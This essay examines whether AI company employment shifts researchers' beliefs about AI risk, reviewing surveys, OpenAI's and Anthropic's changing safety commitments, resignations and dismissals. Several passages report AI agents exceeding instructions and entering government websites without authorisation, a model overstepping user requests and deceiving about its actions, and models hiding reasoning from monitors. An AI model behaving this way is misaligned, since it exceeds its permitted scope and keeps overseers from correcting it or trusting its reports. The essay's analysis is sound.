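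The table gives their median forecasts of annual US economic growth from 2045 to 2049. The last column shows the typical range for the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Respondents saw a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it.

| Group | Growth expected overall | Growth after rapid AI progress | Range for rapid progress |
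|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The groups differ little in what they expect overall, but more in what they think rapid progress would do. An economy growing at 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, while one growing at 3.5% takes 20. But Karger and colleagues found far more disagreement within groups than between them. For example, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of slow progress by 2030 between 16.5% and 60%.

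Interviews show a clearer split over what might happen if AI systems take over AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies, although 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

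Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts more than who is answering. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098.

So far, company leaders have forecast the speed of AI progress more accurately than outsiders, even though they have the most to gain from predicting fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts expected too little progress, superforecasters expected even less, and company leaders mostly expected slightly too much. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI announced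 a solution to one of the Prize problems in September 2026. Todd has a stake in this too, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but the dates are easy to check.

### Why trust and forecasts come apart

A forecast of a test score can be checked within a few years, and insiders and outsiders can study the same published results beforehand. Whether companies develop AI responsibly is much harder to settle, because people have to decide what counts as responsible, how much weight to give an accident, and what a company would do under pressure it has not yet faced. In the laboratory, wishful thinking was strongest where the evidence was most ambiguous, so having a stake in AI should affect people's trust in these companies more than their forecasts of test scores.

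Values also affect these answers more, since people who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about how much worry it deserves. When AI Impacts asked respondents what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than now and 34% chose slower.

Selection would produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI companies are irresponsible has an obvious reason to stay at a university, whatever they expect next year's models to do. People's choice of employer is more closely tied to their trust in AI companies than to their views on economic growth in 2050.

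Company researchers may also know more about how companies behave. They may have seen colleagues delay a launch over a flaw outsiders never heard about. Pew asked about companies in general, so its results can't show whether such experience explains the gap. A survey could measure company researchers' trust in their own employer and in its rivals separately. If they also trust the rivals more than academics do, first-hand knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap.

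### The certainty trough

Comparing insiders with outsiders may miss a difference within the companies. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, argued that certainty about a technology depends on how far a person is from making it. Its makers have doubts because they know where the tests were weak. People who are committed to the technology but only use it, or rely on its makers' reports, are more certain. People who distrust it or favour an alternative are the least certain that it works. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because uncertainty, graphed against distance, dips for the middle group.

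In an AI company, executives, sales staff and policy directors might be in the certainty trough, with fewer doubts about the technology than the engineers who build it. An engineer who has seen a safety test give different results on consecutive days has more reason for doubt than an executive who reads that the model passed. If so, a company's average could hide the difference. Suppose half the staff put the risk of a serious failure at 30% and the other half put it at 10%. Their average of 20% could match the outsiders' average, even though each half differs from it by ten percentage points.

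O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey fits this pattern, because researchers' views were more varied and complex than the public debate suggests. Company researchers' greater worry about hype fits too. But varied opinions don't imply uncertainty, since people who disagree can each be quite sure. The survey also didn't compare the people who build AI with executives who rely on their work.

Ranges are a better measure because they show how unsure each person is. In the Chicago paper's rapid scenario, the AI experts gave the widest range, 7 percentage points, compared with 6 for economists and superforecasters. MacKenzie would expect this of people close to the technology, but nearly half of these experts were policy researchers. The public gave the narrowest range, 4.6 points, although MacKenzie would expect distrustful outsiders to be the least certain.

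### What a single survey can't separate

Selection alone could explain the gap in trust that Pew found. Suppose 52% of a pool of researchers lack confidence in AI companies. If half of those who trust the companies take jobs at one, but only 30% of those who lack confidence do, then 39% of company researchers and 60% of the rest will lack confidence, even though nobody has changed their mind.

An influence effect could produce the same figures. If 60% of all researchers lacked confidence at first, and about a third of the doubters who joined companies gained confidence by working there, 39% of company researchers would still lack it. Pew's data fit selection, influence, and many mixtures of the two equally well.

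Other differences between the groups, such as gender balance, can also distort the comparison. In Pew's survey, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. If companies employ a larger share of men than universities do, some of the difference between their staff's views may be due to gender rather than employer.

Repeated surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds if different people answer each time. The median risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but each survey drew on researchers who had recently published. The rise could reflect growing worry among existing researchers or the arrival of new ones who were already more worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys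 may also include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

Very few of the people in these surveys build the most advanced AI. Pew's category of private companies covers any business whose staff speak at AI conferences. AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented in its sample, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. The Chicago paper did target them, but it includes only 27 company employees, while Anthropic alone had 5,300 staff when it listed its shares. With a sample of 27, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

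Interviews reach more of the relevant people, but those people choose whether to speak. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. One of the 12, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

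### Asking the same people before, during and after

A study that followed the same people into and out of AI companies could separate the effect of working there from selection. Researchers could recruit several thousand doctoral students and young engineers a year or two before they apply for jobs, then ask them the same questions every six months, wherever they end up working.

The study could reuse AI Impacts' question about extinction, Pew's about confidence in companies and the London survey's about whether the public worries too much. It should also ask how likely rival companies would be to continue if one's own company stopped, since the race belief depends on this. Each person should give a range as well as a best guess.

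The best comparison group would be people who received an offer from an AI company and turned it down, since they were good enough to get the job. If J is the average estimate among those who joined, C is the average in the comparison group, and 1 and 2 mark the answers before and after joining, then

influence effect = (J₂ − J₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Suppose the joiners put the risk of catastrophe at 12% before they start and 11% two years later. Over the same two years, a series of accidents raises the comparison group's estimate from 20% to 24%. The joiners' estimate fell by 1 percentage point while the comparison group's rose by 4, so the influence effect is −5 points. Without the job, the joiners would probably have become more worried too. The initial 8-point gap is due to selection.

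This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had joined. Surveying both groups several times before anyone starts work would help to check this. If the future joiners were already growing calmer than the others, the job can't be the only cause of the later difference.

To distinguish learning from motivated reasoning, the study should include some questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as whether a new model will pass a safety test. If joiners become more accurate on these questions, they have probably learned something. If they become more optimistic without becoming more accurate, motivated reasoning is a more likely explanation, though they may also have copied their colleagues.

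Differences in the value of employees' shares could help separate the effect of money on beliefs from the other effects of the job. Two engineers who join the same team six months apart may end up with very different amounts of wealth because the share price rose in between. If money influences beliefs, the richer engineer in such pairs should shift further on average, but the two should shift by about the same amount if colleagues or the work itself matter more.

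Answers after people leave would be harder to interpret. Someone who resigns in alarm will seem more worried afterwards, even though the alarm led to the resignation. Researchers would need that person's answers from well before the decision, and could learn more from people who left because of a layoff or a partner's new job. If those people sold their shares and their estimates moved back towards the comparison group's, the financial stake was probably affecting them. If their estimates didn't change, they may have learned something true, or they may still believe a story they picked up at work, as people did in the mock lawsuits.

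The study would have to be fairly large. Assigning debaters a side shifted their factual beliefs by about an eighth of a standard deviation on average. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, a single survey would need about 1,000 people in each group, and it still couldn't rule out selection. Surveying the same people twice would take about 400 in each group if their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, because much of each person's usual optimism or pessimism cancels out. Anthropic hired more than 4,000 of its staff in the two years before its listing, so one company could supply enough new hires.

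Getting honest answers may be harder than finding enough people. Staff would need to be sure that their employer could never see their answers, so a university or another outside body should hold the data and publish no results for small teams. Some people would stop answering once they joined a company, but their earlier answers would show whether they had been unusually worried or calm.

The Forecasting Research Institute already questions the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026 it again asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8. Of those who answered, 264 experts and superforecasters had also answered nine months earlier. The experts' average had risen by only 0.2 levels, but about a quarter of participants had changed their answer by more than a whole level, some up and some down. If the institute also recorded when panellists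 joined or left AI companies, it could begin to see whether their answers change after they change jobs.

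## What AI companies' commitments and departures show

Nobody has yet followed AI developers through their careers in this way, but their companies have left a chronological record. The companies published promises about when they would stop or slow down, and have since changed some of those promises. Some of their researchers have resigned, and others have stayed and complained. What companies and researchers wrote and did after competition made a promise harder to keep is a rough test of how firmly they held the conviction behind it.

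### What each explanation predicts

People who follow the evidence can't know in advance which way it will move them. If someone puts a risk at p now, and expects to put it at p₁ next year with probability a and at p₂ otherwise, then

p = ap₁ + (1 − a)p₂

A researcher who puts the risk at 20% and sees one chance in three that next year's tests will raise the estimate to 30% must expect it to fall to 15% otherwise. Real evidence can point the same way for several years, but someone who expects their estimate to fall on average is reasoning badly. If evidence explains a change of mind, outsiders with no stake should also find the reasons good.

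Motivated reasoning should shift people's beliefs towards whatever is convenient, especially when a promise is about to become burdensome. The new beliefs are sincere, so people should express them in private too. If they are instead changing their public statements for strategic reasons, their private views don't change, and the company's public statements should increasingly differ from its memos, lobbying and decisions.

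A company's promises are an imperfect guide to its beliefs. It can drop a promise because it has changed its mind about its rivals, even if it still thinks AI is just as dangerous. Different people may also have written the later policy, in which case selection could have changed it without anyone changing their mind.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

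OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when AGI seemed far off. By 2026, keeping it could have meant giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April that year, set out a new list of principles that omitted the promise. The closest replacement is an expectation of "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise in that it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

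There is a respectable argument for the change. Earlier that month, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring" (Euronews, 2026). If he is right, it would be a mistake for everyone to support one leading project, however careful. But Altman didn't give this or any other reason for leaving out the promise, so outsiders can't judge his reasoning, even though the same list commits OpenAI to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

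The promise may not have lapsed. OpenAI kept the charter on its website after the new principles appeared. The campaign Not For Private Gain compared several possible structures for the company and thought the promise would survive under one with 20 requirements from state attorneys general, but would lapse "by default" under another.

Critics also point to OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026) reported that the company removed all safety language from it when it became a for-profit business, and that its board now includes investors who receive a share of the profits. The new statement says OpenAI will ensure AGI "benefits all of humanity", which is almost word for word what the 2018 charter says, so the wording is weak evidence that its priorities changed. The investors' place on the board is stronger evidence, because in 2018 OpenAI also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among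 its employees and stakeholders.

Some of OpenAI's loosening rests on evidence people can check. Altman called the company's old nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" and said it had taught OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from what happened. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, so that is a fair lesson about models of its kind. It is less clear what OpenAI had learned by April 2025, when it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Successful manipulation is hard to observe, so a lack of visible harm is less reassuring.

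The charter might also have been partly strategic from the start. A promise to put safety before winning would have helped a young organisation recruit researchers who feared a race. If that was the promise's purpose, OpenAI could have dropped it without its leaders changing their beliefs. Only private records from 2018 could show whether recruitment was a motive.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

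Anthropic made a more precise promise in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever progress outpaced safety.

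Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry measures are stricter, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards might be more than any single company could achieve. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as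 "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Outsiders can check much of this, but it was not all new to Anthropic. By its own account, the company recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped that governments would have stepped in by the time it needed them. Since then it had learned mainly about governments and the limits of testing, and none of what it learned made AI look safer. The ambiguous test results did not force Anthropic to give up the pause either, because until then it had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

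The justification therefore depends mostly on the argument about rivals, and Anthropic conceded that the situation this argument describes "has not yet arisen". It removed the promise before finding out what pausing alone would do. We would expect this if the company's interests had influenced its belief about the race but not its view of the danger. However, a company that judged its rivals accurately could have done the same.

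Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The mast refers to the story of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him up because he expects to lose his judgement when he hears the Sirens. Anthropic's original promise could have bound the company in the same way, at a time when its staff might badly want to continue. But unlike Ulysses, who knew where the Sirens were, Anthropic had to write its promise before anyone knew what the dangerous models would be like.

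Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that all AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly. It could have kept the pause on paper and defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's spirit.

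The policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay as needed until it matches them |
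| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A less careful rival is close behind or ahead | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation that people who hold the race belief think they are in. The first row requires Anthropic to judge its own lead, and a company that wants to continue has a motive to think its rivals are close.

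Anthropic's earlier revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, but added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help with state weapons programmes, but stopped promising to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, arguing that too few employees could carry out such a theft to affect the risk much. It began applying its safeguards at that level the same month.

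Counting the stricter and looser changes would prove little, because adding a threshold that no model is near doesn't require a company to do anything differently yet. The timing of the May 2025 change looks worse than that of the October 2024 changes, because Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it came into force. But people understand a requirement best when they are about to apply it, so an honest correction could easily come then too. Anthropic revised the policy three more times between the start of April and 26 May 2026.

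The old policy did change what Anthropic built. The company says that the need to comply led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also says the burden was reasonable, so this doesn't show how the company would have behaved if the burden had been severe.

### The calls to slow down and what followed

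OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay quoted by Axios that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

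In passages reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki also said that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but had put other work first, because it felt that self-improving AI and automating alignment research were more urgent. Mowshowitz objected that these two abilities are closely related, and that OpenAI was not trying to steer away from the dangerous one. It is convenient for an AI company to believe that it must keep building its most dangerous technology to make that technology safe. The belief could still be correct, because alignment researchers may need that much help from AI.

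Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Altman agreed and said OpenAI had discussed the question intensively for weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal. Within about two weeks, OpenAI had added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a spokesperson promised more soon (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). By late November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*).

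These releases don't contradict the calls. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm that they are. But without an agreed speed, almost any release schedule fits that description, so nobody can tell from the schedule whether the companies meant what they said.

OpenAI did pause training of its most advanced models in late September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it announced that it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)). The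 model went beyond what users asked for, sometimes without permission, and was more deceptive than GPT-6 about what it had done, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

Pachocki had promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and it did so within about three weeks. This is the best evidence in the episode that the warnings influenced decisions. It also counts against the idea that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic later told Axios that it too had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Both companies evidently considered a short delay acceptable.

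The delay is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders think about the risk of extinction. Customers dislike a model that oversteps its instructions and lies about it, so a company with no fear of catastrophe might also have delayed GPT-6.1. The announcement also came a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House and Altman spoke at OpenAI's annual developer conference. That was a good time to look responsible, although *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news and may have chosen the timing.

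Lobbying is better evidence of whether companies' public statements are strategic, because they do it mostly out of public view. The New York politician Alex Bores accused technology companies of having long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments didn't yet require. It might have had honest objections to how the proposals were drafted, but the proposals would have required something close to the outside scrutiny that Altman later promised.

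Olson reported in a September column, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, that Anthropic had recently refused to let a British AI security agency test its latest model. But the same month, Amodei promised outside evaluators much the same access as employees. He may have changed his mind, or the refusal may have had a specific cause that Anthropic didn't make public.

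The companies give up little by calling for government help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay. Trump then rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto found interpretations of the essay ranging from marketing before a share sale to a proposal that didn't go nearly far enough.

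In February Anthropic gave up a restraint on itself, and in September it asked for one on everybody. Someone who sincerely holds the race belief would do both, but so would a company that wanted to protect its position, because it would not fall behind under a rule that also bound all its rivals. Olson thinks that under Anthropic's logic "nothing could make it stop". That slightly overstates the case, since the policy would require a delay if Anthropic had a clear lead. But in 2026 OpenAI was also at the front, so the policy did not require Anthropic to delay.

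### Kokotajlo and Coxon

A resignation can show how much someone will risk for a belief. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing his equity by refusing to promise not to criticise the company, so money clearly didn't determine what he believed then. He now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of dangerous AI, including one that Patel interviewed him about in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. His current job gives him an interest in people being alarmed about AI, but he took the financial risk before he had that job.

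The agreement may be more informative than his refusal. People who sign such an agreement can't tell the public what worried them, so outsiders can't tell whether a former employee who says nothing was content or silenced. If ten people left in alarm and nine signed, the public would hear from only one and might take that person for an eccentric. Anthropic has since promised that its agreements with staff won't stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

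Jacob Coxon's case is less clear-cut. He spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the last four months at Anthropic. Shares there start to vest after six months, so he left with no Anthropic equity. He kept his OpenAI shares, however. Asked why at a Stanford event, he replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money" (NDTV). He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. This seems inconsistent with his reported pledge to donate his equity, so he may have changed his mind, or one of the accounts may be incomplete.

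Keeping the shares doesn't make his warning insincere. He stood to get richer if OpenAI succeeded, yet he said publicly that the company was gambling with people's lives. He would hardly have done that if his shares had determined his beliefs. His candour shows that a person can hold a frightening belief and a profitable stake at the same time, which makes it harder to infer what developers believe from what they own.

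Coxon later said, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving", because he might have had more effect by staying and doing safety research. He didn't rule out going back. A return would bring him a large salary, so a critic could call his doubt convenient, but the doubt is also reasonable after seeing what a resignation did and didn't achieve. His public statements don't show which explanation is right, and he described himself as confused about the whole situation.

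He also claimed that his former employers "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a "mass exodus" of staff. If he is right, the September calls were strategic statements aimed at the companies' own employees. His claim is an inference, since he worked on training models and doesn't seem to have sat in the meetings where executives decided what to say. If the threat of an exodus does make executives more careful, each worried employee who leaves weakens that threat.

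The Palisade Research interviews show that people can speak frankly without resigning, since Mary Phuong still worked at Google DeepMind when she gave hers. But testimony from 12 people who chose to speak can't show how common their worries are, or whether they had them before taking the job.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies can also remove people. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

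The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages. A safety researcher can break a sensible rule for protecting company secrets, but a company that wanted to get rid of critics would also be likely to find a rule they had broken. If the researchers' account is right, management was selecting against critics by dismissing them. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals could make the remaining staff more cautious in what they say, because those who don't know the details may guess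 that criticism was the real offence. Outsiders would then hear less disagreement even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

### The fears of those who stay

There was still disagreement on 24 November, when Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that the debate had spread to whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety and had lost touch with the risks.

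OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. On the morning the report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, in premarket trading (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*). The fall may have had other causes, but staff could hardly have thought that talk of uncontrollable models would reliably support the share price.

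The report describes the people who spoke to Axios as far from calm in the weeks after a listing had made most of Anthropic's staff millionaires. If money strongly bent beliefs, one would expect the company's staff to be calm. But two dozen people would be less than half of one per cent of Anthropic's staff alone, and contented people rarely call a reporter. The word "many" is the sources' own estimate of what their colleagues think.

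New evidence could explain the alarm. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by IBTimes UK, said that attitudes among his acquaintances at the companies began to shift in June, as models became more persistent and internal tests revealed new abilities. That was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and well before Coxon's post, which Olson says people viewed nearly 150 million times. Curran's account is only one person's impression of people he knows, but if it is accurate, the headlines alone don't explain the worry.

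Insiders also see things that outsiders can't. Parekh describes one research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens, the pieces of words that AI models read and write, in about 36 hours. He estimates that the most generous consumer subscription would allow about a tenth of that in the same time. People who work with models at that scale may know more about their dangers. But the companies don't publish details of their unreleased models, so outsiders can't check, as Inc. Russia pointed out. Insiders may have reasons that outsiders would accept but never get to see.

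### Whether departures leave a more uniform staff

By June 2025, at least ten people, several of them senior managers, had left leading AI companies because of serious fears about the technology, according to an Axios count cited in Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language summary. The count can't show that the companies are losing their most worried staff, because it doesn't include worried people who stayed or unworried people who left.

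Suppose a company has 100 worried employees and 1,000 calm ones. If 10 of the worried and 100 of the calm leave in a year, both groups have lost a tenth of their members, and the worried still make up 9.1% of the staff. If 30 of the worried and 50 of the calm leave, the worried share falls to 6.9%. Newspapers would report the worried employees' resignations in both cases, and hardly anyone would notice the calm employees leaving.

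None of the leading companies appears to have published figures that would distinguish these cases. Overall retention rates aren't enough, since a company could keep 90% of its staff and still lose most of its critics. The figures would have to group leavers by what they believed before they considered leaving, and such records probably don't exist. Exit interviews are a poor substitute because people tend to justify a decision to leave after making it, and those who want a reference tend to withhold some of their reasons.

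Departures on the reported scale could hardly change the average belief at a large company. If a thousand employees put the risk at 14% on average and ten who put it at 50% resign, the average falls only to 13.6%. Most of Anthropic's staff had been hired within two years of the listing, so recruitment must have affected the average there far more than resignations did. Departures can change the average more on a small team. If 30 safety researchers put the risk at 25% on average and the five most worried, who each put it at 50%, leave together, the average among the rest falls to 20%. Those five may also have been the most willing to tell an executive that a launch should wait.

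## Rules on pay, speech, governance and outside checking

To keep those five researchers, and to keep them saying when a launch should wait, an AI company could change how it pays them or protect them when they speak. It could also let outsiders check its work and overrule its executives. Changes to pay act mainly on the influence effect, while protection for speech acts on strategic statement and on who leaves. An outside check can catch an error whatever its cause, provided the checker doesn't share it. Nobody has run a proper trial of these remedies at an AI company, and the best evidence comes from studies using jars of coins and studies of Indian textile mills.

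### Shares, cash and donations

The reader who questioned Carlsmith's decision to accept equity argued that staff who judge a company's safety should own no equity in it, because someone who evaluates a model should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Signs of danger will probably be ambiguous, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous, which fits the results of the pattern experiments.

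Carlsmith was unsure which rule would be best. The leading companies could pay everyone in cash instead of shares, or only safety staff, while keeping total pay the same. If safety staff gave up their shares and got nothing in return, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable. Carlsmith thought this last rule would weaken the influence effect but worsen selection, because many strong researchers care about both safety and money. Some of the people it put off would take better-paid jobs building the systems.

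Pay packages that are equal when a company grants them may not stay equal. An Anthropic employee who took $1 million in cash in 2024, instead of options on $1 million of stock, would have had no reason to hope for a higher share price, but would have been about $65 million poorer at the listing.

Others replied that shares can make a warning more persuasive. An employee who owns shares can tell colleagues that they should accept a delay even though everyone in the room will lose money. This works less well in public, because outsiders can't easily tell what is good for the company, and many think that talk of extinction benefits it. Owning shares also makes an employee's reassurances less convincing. An evaluator whose reports usually end in a release will more often need people to believe a reassurance than a warning.

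Anthropic's staff could sell their shares much more easily once the company listed. Selling removes the financial motive but may leave the beliefs that formed under it, as the mock lawsuits suggest. Some shares also carry important voting rights, so selling them can shift control to buyers who may care less about safety. A policy analyst whose wife is president of a leading AI company gave this as one reason she wasn't planning to sell all her shares. He added that he couldn't claim to be impartial even if she did.

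Delayed pay can make people care about what happens after a launch. British banking rules introduced after the 2008 crisis let banks reclaim bonuses years later if a banker's decisions turn out badly. An AI company could likewise reclaim bonuses after a model theft or a cyberattack, which would probably come to light within a few years, but it couldn't do so after human extinction. Delaying pay also works badly if the pay is in shares, because it gives the employee a stake in the share price for longer. A fixed sum in cash avoids that problem.

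Employees who pledge shares to charity have less to lose personally, but they still have a stake in the company's success. Anthropic's donation matching can increase that stake. Early employees could pledge up to half their equity to charity, and the company would add three dollars for each dollar they gave. If someone pledged $10 million of shares and the match was also in shares, a 10% fall in the share price would cost their chosen charities $4 million, compared with $1 million without the match.

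No experiment has tested whether AI staff change their estimates when their shares are taken away. A general ban on equity might achieve less than its supporters hope if belonging to a side biases people more than the amount of money they stand to gain. The case for a ban is stronger for the few people who decide whether a model is safe to release. Paying them in cash instead of equity would affect few recruits and would make their decisions easier to trust, even if the decisions stayed the same.

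### Declaring a conflict

Disclosure costs a company much less than changing how it pays people. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, were advisers or guessers. Guessers saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for judging its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for a guesser to read.

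Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high, and for half of this second group, the guesser read about this incentive in a note in large bold type. Each adviser also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
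|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. The gap between the advice and the guess grew by only about $2.50, so guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Their average guess with disclosure was very close to the truth, but only because people tended to underestimate the jars' value. The individual guesses were further off. The fall in guessers' earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

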